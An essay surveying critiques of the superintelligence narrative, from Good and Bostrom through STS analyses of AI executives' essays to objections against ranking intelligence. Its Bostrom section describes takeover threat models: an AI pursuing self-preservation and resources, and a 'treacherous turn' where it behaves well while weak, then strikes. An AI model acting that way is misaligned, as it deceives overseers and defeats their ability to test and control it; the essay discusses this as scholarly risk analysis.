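# Critiques of the superintelligence narrative and proposals for democratic alternatives

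## The superintelligence story and its critics

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Most writers distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most cognitive work, but they do not agree on what would count as either. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, while Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* requires only most cognitive tasks. People using these two definitions could disagree about whether a given system is AGI. The Outlook India article adds that superintelligence has no agreed technical threshold.

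Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and engineers have predicted that machines will surpass human ability, perhaps soon and perhaps very fast, and will then either solve humanity's largest problems or destroy humanity. Critical theorists, scholars of science and technology, and political economists object to this story. Some of them propose other visions of good AI, based on public deliberation, common ownership and a say for workers.

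### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known early version of the superintelligence story comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", defined as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make".

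Part of this is true by definition, since a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity also outdoes them at designing machines. Two other claims are not true by definition, and one of them is that people can build such a machine. In an earlier essay, Good (1962) guessed at the cost. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more.

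The other claim is that each improvement leaves the next one within reach. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) summarises the philosopher David Thorstad's objection to this claim. He points to slowing hardware growth, falling research productivity and physical limits, and concludes that sustained exponential growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. If he is right, the intelligence explosion stops, though possibly only after machines have surpassed human ability.

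People who quote Good tend to leave out a condition that Barrat includes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good expected that people would have to ask the machine how to control it, rather than assuming they would work it out themselves.

### The singularitarians

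In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "the Singularity" for the moment when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming in the medium term and, unlike ordinary forecasters, call for people to steer it towards benefit. They think superintelligence would be good if handled well, and some have arranged their working lives around it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with a 2005 book and put the date at about 2045, arguing that computing has long improved exponentially. The science journalist John Horgan replied in 2008 that the singularity was a religious vision, not a scientific one.

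Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000 and co-founded the Singularity Institute that year. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent system would not automatically be benevolent, and he started working on how to make one friendly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), also at the institute, thought that humans might create human-level AI this century and that systems far beyond humanity might follow "fairly rapidly".

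### Bostrom's argument for loss of control

The most influential version of the warning is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Simeone quotes it at length. The book relies on two theses about goals that Bostrom had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Its argument is roughly as follows.

1. An AI that reaches human-level general ability may go far beyond it quickly. Bostrom allows for slow and moderate transitions but thinks that a takeoff "will likely be explosive".
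2. The project that gets there first may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.
3. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis). A very capable machine need not share human values.
4. Some sub-goals help with almost any final goal, so very different agents will tend to pursue them (the instrumental convergence thesis). Staying in operation and acquiring resources are the standard examples.
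5. A superintelligence with the wrong final goal would therefore have both reason and power to take what humans need to live, and humanity could quickly become extinct.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a superintelligent machine kills people without malice when it begins a global construction project that destroys their habitat.

The orthogonality thesis predicts very little on its own, since it leaves open what a machine's goals will be. The prediction comes from instrumental convergence, which makes superintelligent behaviour slightly more predictable from a human standpoint, according to a post at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). *Bostrom on superintelligence* (Danaher, 2014) points out that Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligence *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. To conclude that it probably will, one needs a further claim about how developers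 will build and train these systems, and much of the dispute between Bostrom's supporters and his critics is about that claim.

Bostrom argues that a weak AI might cooperate until it is strong enough to strike, which he calls the "treacherous turn". This answers the obvious objection that developers would notice a dangerous system during testing. But if safe and treacherous systems would both behave well while weak, observing good behaviour does little to tell them apart.

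### One premise, two endings

The promise of abundance and the warning of extinction both assume that superintelligence is possible and near. In a 1959 text quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Good already expected machines to take over all the problems of science and technology, and he thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

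Both endings depend on the same capability. A machine that could end disease and scarcity would have to out-think every research institute and government on Earth, and that ability would make it dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal. So people can move from one ending to the other without giving up the premise. Yudkowsky did so in 2000, and Good did so late in life. In biographical notes from 1998, which Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from preventing a machine takeover. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but argued for building them anyway, since a more competent culture stands a better chance against plagues and asteroids.

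An objection to the premise therefore counts against the utopian and the pessimist alike. Evidence of fast progress helps them both.

### A working term in 2026

By late 2026, the word "superintelligence" appears in job titles and bills. Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang joined Meta in 2025 to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs. On 22 November 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving", days after an Anthropic mathematician claimed, so far without verification, to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude model. In the post, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field, but finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of machines that improve themselves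 without constraint. He also called it "lazy" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open problem.

Politicians also use the word, though not always in the same sense. The progressive news site Common Dreams notes that President Trump uses it to mean artificial intelligence in general. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency. To enforce such a ban, a court would need to know what counts as superintelligence, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

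### Who the critics are

Critical theorists, working in the tradition of the Frankfurt School, study how ideas help sustain domination. They ask who ends up giving orders and who ends up taking them once a society accepts that superintelligence is coming. Leggett reverses Bostrom's picture by arguing that people have already built the uncontrolled superintelligence, a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could and whose single overriding goal is a return to capital. Bareis and colleagues single out his paper as a rare analysis of corporate power.

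Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how social choices, institutions and beliefs shape science and technology. They ask how a future nobody can observe becomes credible enough to attract funding and legislation. Political economists ask who profits, looking at who owns the chips, data centres and platforms, and at what a company gains when investors believe its product will soon surpass humanity. Other critics study the story's origins. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, for example, link the pursuit of AGI to seven movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

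These critics disagree with one another, sometimes even about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls it "a mere logical possibility" and would rather people worried about war, famine and pollution. Leggett thinks that something deserving the name already exists. Common Dreams collected reactions to Wang's post that show a similar split. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger is "technofascists". The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of the post but objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that government should step in. Fithian called for an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the halt international. That remedy follows naturally from his reading of the situation, but someone who shares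 Prescod-Weinstein's view would need a different reason to support it.

### What a review of 81 papers found

Bareis and colleagues, drawing on science and technology studies (STS) and technology assessment, conducted the most systematic review of how academics argue that AI poses an existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of peer-reviewed work, and found 233 records. Removing duplicates and screening abstracts left 110 papers, and closer reading cut these to 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one. They examined how the papers define AI and its risk, how the papers handle time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions they discuss.

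Bareis and colleagues found that many authors move from AI to AGI, and from there to consciousness or sentience, without showing how a machine would acquire either. They suggest that AGI is more a mindset than a theory. They also found confident probability estimates that have little support and vary widely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that language agents could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%, while Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give their authors an authority that the methods do not justify. Almost none of the papers mentioned material or social conditions, and they presented AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow.

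The last finding is the most damaging to the story, because Good's explosion depends on a steady supply of chips, energy and money that somebody has to provide. The complaint about consciousness is less damaging. Bostrom doesn't mention consciousness in any of his steps, and Good was already writing in 1970 about machines that take over and leave a "zombie world" with nobody there to be interested. The sample is also limited to indexed journal articles, so it excludes Bostrom's 2014 book, and the reviewers note that critics seem to publish elsewhere.

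They conclude that these futures are "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems that it would be nice to have, and that policymakers need not prioritise them. That goes further than their evidence. They grant that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and a conclusion left unsupported by weak arguments in 81 papers could still be true.

### Three questions that run together

The same review includes a checklist for judging claims about AI catastrophe. One item is whether a paper assumes exponential growth, which is relevant to whether the story is true. Another is whether the author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI, which is relevant to the effects of telling the story and who benefits. Critics also ask whose values the story reflects, including what it treats as a good future and who chose that future. A financial or political interest is a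 good reason to check a claim more carefully, but not to dismiss it without checking.

Wang's post shows why a forecast's accuracy and its usefulness to the company making it have to be judged separately. Even if his forecast is correct, it could help Meta by presenting the company as a responsible builder of something momentous while leaving the industry to decide whether to build it, which is Fithian's complaint. That benefit would not make the forecast false, since a true warning can be useful to the person who gives it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reported the post alongside the news that the Nasdaq had lost its entire 2026 gain that same week. The fall may suggest a motive to a suspicious reader, but it is not evidence about what machines will be able to do.

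Neither answer settles the question of values. Wang wants a future in which "all humans have greater agency and empowerment". A reader could accept his forecast, trust his motives and still think equality or democratic control matters more, or that the head of one company's laboratory is the wrong person to set the goal. Fithian and Prescod-Weinstein disagree about whether superintelligence is coming, but both object to the people who now control the technology.

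## How company forecasts come to look inevitable

Investors fund the future that AI companies forecast, and governments base strategies on it. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) have long studied how forecasts shape investment and policy for other technologies, including nuclear power, biotechnology and high-definition television. They usually ask what people do once they believe a forecast, and whether those actions rule out other futures, rather than whether the forecast is accurate.

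### Imaginaries, expectations and vanguards

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the *sociotechnical imaginary* in 2009 to describe how countries tie their scientific and technological projects to ideas about what kind of nation they are. South Korea, for instance, made nuclear energy central to its picture of itself as a developing state. As Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne recount in *Shaping the future*, Jasanoff broadened the definition in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about.

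The definition excludes an engineer's private hunch, which is not collectively held, and a fashionable idea that no ministry, company or law supports, which is not institutionally stabilised. Public performance covers the speeches, demonstrations and policy papers in which people act as though the future were already on its way. "Desirable" means that an imaginary includes both a prediction and a view of how people ought to live. BSLS's *Sheila Jasanoff and Sang Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), a review of the 2015 book, reports Jasanoff's complaint that social theorists had written much about how shared imagination sustains nations but remarkably little about the part science and infrastructure play in it. In her account the influence runs both ways. According to Harvard STS Program's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, imagined futures help justify investment in science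 and technology, and the resulting advances reaffirm the state.

The *sociology of expectations* deals with narrower claims, such as the year a treatment will reach patients. Its researchers treat stating an expectation as an action with consequences. Nerlich (2017) explains that when people portray the future in a certain way, they prompt others to act, for example by investing, and those actions help bring that future about. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) examines how a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, all of which make it more likely to come true.

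A *vanguard vision* comes from the people closest to a new technology. Stephen Hilgartner developed the idea in work on synthetic biology. Barkett explains in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) that a vanguard claims the authority to define which futures are possible, which are desirable and which to avoid.

Together, these concepts describe a possible sequence. A small vanguard announces a vision of the future, and specific expectations make it credible and attract resources. If enough institutions and citizens come to share the vision, it becomes an imaginary, though presumably most visions never get that far.

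Jasanoff and Kim first wrote about governments, which answer to voters at least in principle. AI companies don't have to, but Barkett applies the concept to them too, arguing that a chief executive's essay has the same function as a government's science policy paper. Both present a particular future as settled and one institution as its rightful steward.

### How a forecast gathers support

If the head of a leading AI company announces that machines will match human experts within a few years, people will take the claim much more seriously than if an anonymous blogger had made it. The chief executive knows about systems that almost nobody outside a few companies can examine, so outsiders have trouble checking the claim.

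Investors who find the forecast credible buy in early, and researchers move to where they expect the important work to happen. *A Sociology of Expectations* notes that expectations matter especially before a technology has proved its usefulness, when it still needs funding. AI has depended on such expectations from the start. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to present a research programme and raise money for it, as Rehak recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2025).

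The promise then becomes an obligation, which is the central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993). A company that has raised billions on the prospect of AGI has to show its investors some progress towards it. Its competitors have to keep up, and a government that has told voters about an AI race has to take part in one. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found signs of this in 2022 when they compared national AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, summarise Bareis and Katzenbach's conclusion that such strategies create a "lock-in", because investments must produce returns and promises must be fulfilled.

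Rival research loses money, and it loses people when young scientists join companies building language models instead. Barkett describes a broader loss that he calls foreclosure. Nobody argues against developing AI more slowly or under different institutions, he says, because those options never come up. This is the least documented step. A boom can increase total spending on AI, so money for one approach doesn't always come out of another's budget. Showing that it did would require tracking grants and careers over many years.

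Finally, the systems improve, and observers take the improvement as proof that the forecast was right all along. But heavy spending could have produced the same progress whether the technology was bound to arrive or people merely chose to pay for it, so we can't infer from the progress which was the case.

Progress is still good evidence that an approach can work, because many forecasts have failed even with financial backing. Rehak notes that AI produced no concrete, usable breakthroughs in the 1960s and 1970s, despite grand predictions. Brown describes life scientists and those who study them as caught in cycles of hype and disappointment. But progress doesn't show that anyone had to pursue the approach, or had to do so at this speed and through these companies.

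### Two essays by chief executives

Barkett, of Columbia University, looked for this process in two essays from 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, on his personal website on 23 September. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long, in October. Neither man announced a product or a technical finding. Altman writes in short, confident statements while Amodei hedges and goes into detail, but Barkett argues that both rely on the same four rhetorical operations.

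Barkett calls the first *self-exemption*, which means disowning the role of prophet and then playing it. Amodei begins by explaining why he has avoided talking about AI's benefits, and says he is put off by AI leaders who act "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts cures for most mental illness, a doubling of the human lifespan, and an "eternal 1991" in which liberal democracy has won for good. Barkett doesn't accuse him of bad faith, but thinks the disclaimer makes the predictions more persuasive by presenting Amodei as someone who has seen through the hype. He answers the objection that careful writers always hedge before making strong claims by saying that a real hedge would narrow the claims that follow, and this one doesn't.

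His evidence from Altman is weaker, consisting only of a concession that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", followed by an assurance that the upside is tremendous. Altman admits a risk there but doesn't disown the role of prophet. On this evidence, Amodei may be the only one who exempts himself.

*Teleological naturalization* means presenting the recent decisions of particular companies as the next stage of history. Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone decides to walk it. He also objects to Altman's summary of the research, "deep learning worked", because it leaves out the investors, the bets and the competing approaches.

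*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), a critical study of how prominent commentators talk about AI, notes that for decades nobody knew whether neural networks would beat other methods. Benchmark tests eventually showed that they did. Amodei writes that the rule of law and democracy are "where humanity was already headed" and that AI offers a way to get there sooner. He qualifies this in the same sentence with "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", so he stops short of the inevitability that Barkett finds in both essays.

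By *qualified acknowledgment*, Barkett means admitting a problem in a way that leaves the optimistic conclusion untouched. On jobs, Altman writes, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and adds that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Amodei goes further and lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the physical world
- the need for data
- the complexity of some problems
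- constraints imposed by people
- the laws of physics

He guesses that AI could make biological discovery at least ten times faster, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five or ten. He is also open to a thousand years of progress in the same period. Barkett rightly complains that no model produced these numbers and that they make speculation feel like calculation. But Barkett also accepts that the five limits are a real attempt to work out where more intelligence stops helping. They arguably pass his own test for a hedge, since they give reasons to expect less.

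In the remaining operation, *implicit indispensability*, the author describes a future that seems out of reach without his company but never presents the company as a business. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, and Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's. One device Barkett identifies is a "we" that shifts between humanity and the firm. Amodei's last line, "We have the opportunity to play some small role in making it real", can be read either way. Another device is the appeal to humanitarian benefits. Amodei imagines that AI-driven growth could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head within a decade, so anyone who wants to slow down must explain why poor and sick people should wait. Barkett objects that these people appear in the essays only as beneficiaries and have no part in deciding what to build.

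Barkett argues that two competitors with different cultures had good reason to sound different. Because their essays have the same structure anyway, he concludes that the rhetoric comes at least partly from the companies' shared position. Two essays are too few to support a broad generalisation, and Barkett limits his claim to firms at the technical frontier that stress safety, address policymakers and claim that civilisation is at stake. He adds that no other firm fits this description, which protects the claim from counterexamples but also means that nobody can test it on a third company.

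Barkett's categories also cover a rather wide range of statements. A reader could classify the claim in Wang's post that superintelligence is arriving as naturalization, and the post's complaint about treating it as inevitable as self-exemption. It is hard to think of anything an executive could write about the future that would count against the theory, except a forecast with caveats that clearly limit what it claims.

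Barkett acknowledges a larger gap, which is that he read the essays but did not study their readers. He therefore calls the essays attempts to create an imaginary and leaves open whether they succeeded. This means he has documented two vanguard visions, by Jasanoff's 2015 definition. His evidence is also limited to a single kind of text, written by two members of an elite. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* advises researchers to combine several kinds of evidence, including interviews, observation, images and public controversies, and warns that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites.

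Other research is mixed on how far the idea has spread. The four governments in Bareis and Katzenbach's study were calling AI inevitable at least two years before either essay appeared, so Altman and Amodei may have been repeating a settled idea more than creating one. But Onur Bakiner read 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act and found that organisations disagreed even about how far law can guide technology, which would be surprising if a single vision had displaced the others.

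### Manifestos from three camps

People other than company leaders also write about AI's future with great confidence. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), represented those who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represented accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible. The critics' text was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on the harm AI does now. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined what future each text describes, how it portrays the social order, what role it gives science and technology, and whom it presents as able to change the outcome.

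| | MIRI (2025) | Andreessen (2023) | DAIR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Misaligned superintelligence disempowers or kills humanity unless states stop or strictly control its development | Growth and abundance without limit | Technology serves marginalised communities, who may refuse harmful systems |
| Social order | Laboratories don't take the danger seriously, and in the end everyone loses | Builders and markets drive progress, while regulators and sceptics obstruct it | Communities help to lead research and get paid for taking part |
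| Science and technology | Progress that could slip out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | A political matter that should follow community needs |
| Who can change the outcome | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Grassroots movements |

The three camps disagree about nearly everything in the table. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and dismisses cautious people as Luddites or communists, while DAIR holds that declining to build a system can be the right decision. Oldenburg and Papyshev nevertheless conclude that all three are deterministic, in that each describes a coming future that only its own remedy can change.

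Oldenburg and Papyshev include critics of the companies in this. They find that DAIR rejects the idea that technology develops along a fixed course but replaces it with a "societal determinism". In DAIR's view, funders, research norms and powerful institutions will steer AI towards deeper inequality unless communities organise against it and power changes hands. If so, scholars who object when Altman presents the future as inevitable should check whether their own work does the same, because a critic who treats every AI system as certain to be an instrument of oppression also stops considering other outcomes.

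The word "deterministic" is too strong here, however. A doctor who says that an infection will spread without treatment is not a determinist. MIRI asks governments to build an "off switch" and DAIR asks communities to refuse harmful systems, and neither request would make sense if the outcome were already fixed. The comparison does support the more modest claim that each camp tends to recognise a single remedy and a single group of people who can apply it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe critical scholars as implying that governance is futile and, in the same paragraph, as supporters of regulation who influenced the AI Act. It is difficult to see how both can be true of the same people. MIRI's text is also an odd example of an imaginary, because Jasanoff's definition covers *desirable* futures and most of what MIRI describes is a disaster.

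Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in public policy. The AI Act, for example, sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to decide which models needed attention. But they say they don't know whether ideas travel from manifestos to officials through lobbying, the media or some other channel. A regulator might choose a computing threshold simply because it is easy to measure.

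They would prefer that governments record the harm AI does, try out rules on a small scale and revise them. They acknowledge the objection from MIRI's side that a society gets no second try after losing control of a superintelligent machine, but leave it unresolved.

### Investors, urgency and the chance of being right

A simpler explanation is that the two chief executives are serving their companies' interests. The companies need enormous amounts of capital and the goodwill of regulators. Talk of inevitability supports a high valuation, and talk of curing disease helps keep regulators friendly. Barkett raises this explanation and calls it "not wrong", only incomplete. He thinks an executive who writes about the fate of civilisation also helps create the role of authorised steward of humanity's future, and then speaks in that role.

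Stricter disclosure rules might be enough if the essays are a sales pitch. But if they help create the authority they seem to express, Barkett argues, companies should have to appear in public forums as commercial parties whose interests others can contest on equal terms.

The essays alone aren't enough to determine which reading is better. It would help to know whether the same executives speak differently to different audiences, for instance whether they drop the humanitarian language when they write to shareholders. Barkett reasonably left out shareholder letters and congressional testimony to keep the texts comparable, but this ruled out a comparison that could have distinguished between the two readings.

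As with Wang's post, having a motive for making a forecast doesn't make the forecast false, and Barkett says his argument doesn't show that Altman or Amodei is wrong about what AGI will mean. Investors also sometimes fund a technology because they have seen it improve, so investment can be a result of progress as well as a cause. If systems keep improving on tests that the companies don't control, that supports the forecast. The forecast would also still be correct if it came true only because people believed it.

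Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are more worried about how confident timelines affect politics. They examined 31 texts by prominent commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Thirteen came from enthusiasts, ten from people who expect catastrophe and five from critics, and the other three presented several views. Both enthusiasts and catastrophists claimed that AI was accelerating and that somebody had to act at once. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that this urgency makes slow democratic procedures look dispensable and the companies look best placed to respond.

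They also argue that the short timelines lacked a technical basis, but their evidence, the weaknesses of GPT-4 and other early models, is out of date. The political argument doesn't depend on that evidence. Still, if the short timelines are right, the urgency is real and parliaments have little time, even if that urgency suits the companies. That would be a reason to begin public deliberation early.

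An executive can also sincerely believe that powerful AI is inevitable. If his company stopped work, its rivals would probably carry on, and Good gave much the same reason in 1998 for thinking that nobody could prevent a machine takeover. But the situation each company takes as given results partly from what all of them are doing, and governments can change that by law or treaty. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced to ban superintelligence rests on that assumption, as does Amodei's 2026 call for the industry to slow down.

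## The objection to ranking intelligence on a single scale

Anyone who predicts that machines will surpass human intelligence assumes that machines and people can have different amounts of the same thing. Some critics reject that assumption, so they object to the idea of superintelligence itself as well as to companies' predictions of when it will arrive.

1. "Superintelligence" presupposes a single quantity that a machine can have more of than any person.
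2. Scientists constructed that quantity to rank people, and they built in their own views about which abilities, and which people, mattered most.
3. The idea of superintelligence therefore carries contested values, even when the people using it think they are making a purely technical claim.

An opinion column at ITWeb, a technology news site, argues that the word "risks collapsing distinct capacities into one property that can simply be increased". Speed, recall, reasoning and good judgement in unfamiliar situations are different abilities, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

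### How intelligence became a ranking

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) describes how people have used the concept of intelligence to justify ruling others. He begins with Aristotle, who argued that people with reason are born to rule and that a person without it is "a slave by nature". For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans justified power by divine or inherited right instead. Aristotle's argument became useful again in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonial powers needed an excuse for conquest. Europeans could claim that colonised peoples had inferior minds and were therefore unfit to govern themselves.

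Later defenders of this hierarchy tried to support it with measurements. Some measured skulls, but the facts had discredited that project by the middle of the nineteenth century. The English scientist Francis Galton then tried to measure ability more directly. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he set out to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success in life. Galton, who also invented the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they were less intelligent, and that society should discourage them from having children.

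The French psychologist Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test in 1905 to find children who had fallen so far behind that they needed special education. He didn't design it for fine rankings, but American psychologists in the eugenics movement used it to rank people. Lewis Terman of Stanford published a revised version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million US Army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked "Nordic" people highest and Black Americans lowest. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless, but by then it had contributed to racial segregation and much stricter immigration laws.

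Cave suggests that this history still affects how people think about AI. One example is the belief that intelligence produced "everything that civilization has to offer", as Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in 2014. Psychologists who study intelligence tests claim less. Ian Deary, for example, notes that the tests don't measure creativity, wisdom, leadership or altruism. Cave also suggests that affluent white men worry most about superintelligence because claims of superior intellect have long justified their position, though that doesn't settle whether they are right to worry.

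Cave himself says that this history doesn't discredit all intelligence research, and he doesn't ask anyone to stop using the word "intelligence". A scale built for a bad purpose may still measure something, and Binet's purpose was fairly decent. So critics also have to show that today's definitions contain contested values.

### Values in definitions of AGI

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval.

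They find such decisions throughout the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a standard that gives no weight to unpaid work. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, but other definitions leave out physical tasks. In 2023 the researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and factual accuracy. A reader who cared more about accuracy than about translation could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

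Every definition requires choices like these, so Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider them mistakes. They object that a few engineers and companies make the choices for everyone and present them as technical. They want the people AI will affect to take part, and they doubt that publishing the choices would be enough, because most people lack the expertise to use that information to develop an alternative.

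This supports the claim that definitions of AGI contain values, but it doesn't show that the definitions fail to refer to anything real. "Health" is a value-laden word too, but it still describes real differences between people's bodies.

### Six traps for AI researchers

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of criticism into advice for the field. It describes six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

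The *illusion of consensus* arises when people use one word for different goals. For example, some definitions of AGI require a system to perform every intellectual task, while others require only most of them. Vague goals also lead to what the paper calls *supercharging bad science*, because imprecise claims can't be refuted. One study treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination", a word that normally refers to a human faculty.

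*Presuming value-neutrality* means treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on political or ethical choices. The paper's example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 attempt to define a "universal intelligence". In a *goal lottery*, luck or incentives lead researchers to pursue a goal that its merits don't justify. For instance, researchers pursue high benchmark scores because they bring money and reputation, even though the scores poorly reflect how systems perform in real use.

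*Generality debt* builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has none. *Normalized exclusion* means that the people a technology will affect have no part in setting its goals. For example, according to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft, which expect AGI to change everyone's life, had privately agreed that OpenAI would have achieved it once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

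Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider group of people choose them. But researchers chased benchmarks and excluded outsiders long before AGI became a popular goal, and the paper doesn't measure how much the pursuit of AGI has worsened either problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that a better definition might avoid some of the traps, but they reply that people like AGI because it offers one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the words "intelligence" and "general" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

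If the field does want a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is even vaguer than AGI, and it recreates the illusion of consensus because almost everyone could endorse it while meaning something different. They do propose democratic deliberation about what counts as a benefit, but then that deliberation, more than the goal itself, would determine what the field pursues.

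### Intelligence spread over people, tools and institutions

Other critics reject the idea that intelligence is located inside a single head or a single model. Disability advocates argue that standardised tests ignore what disabled people can do in a broader social setting. According to Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, a review of Rua Williams's book of the same name, Williams thinks AI now separates "worthy and unworthy minds" much as eugenics separated worthy and unworthy lives. (Gebru and Torres make a related claim about the ancestry of the movements that pursue AGI.)

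*Unsocial Intelligence* discusses Attard-Frost's account of intelligence as a performance that depends on the agent, its surroundings and whoever is measuring it. On this account, test scores show how an agent performed under particular conditions, and may show little about how it would perform under others. The paper acknowledges that this makes systems harder to compare. Embodied accounts also count physical skill as part of intelligence, which is why Wozniak's coffee test is harder than it sounds.

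The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, building on John Dewey, treats democracy as a form of social intelligence in which citizens bring different experience to a problem, argue about it, try a solution and revise it. She illustrates this with Bina Agarwal's study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had household work to do. Excluding women made the groups less fair and less efficient.

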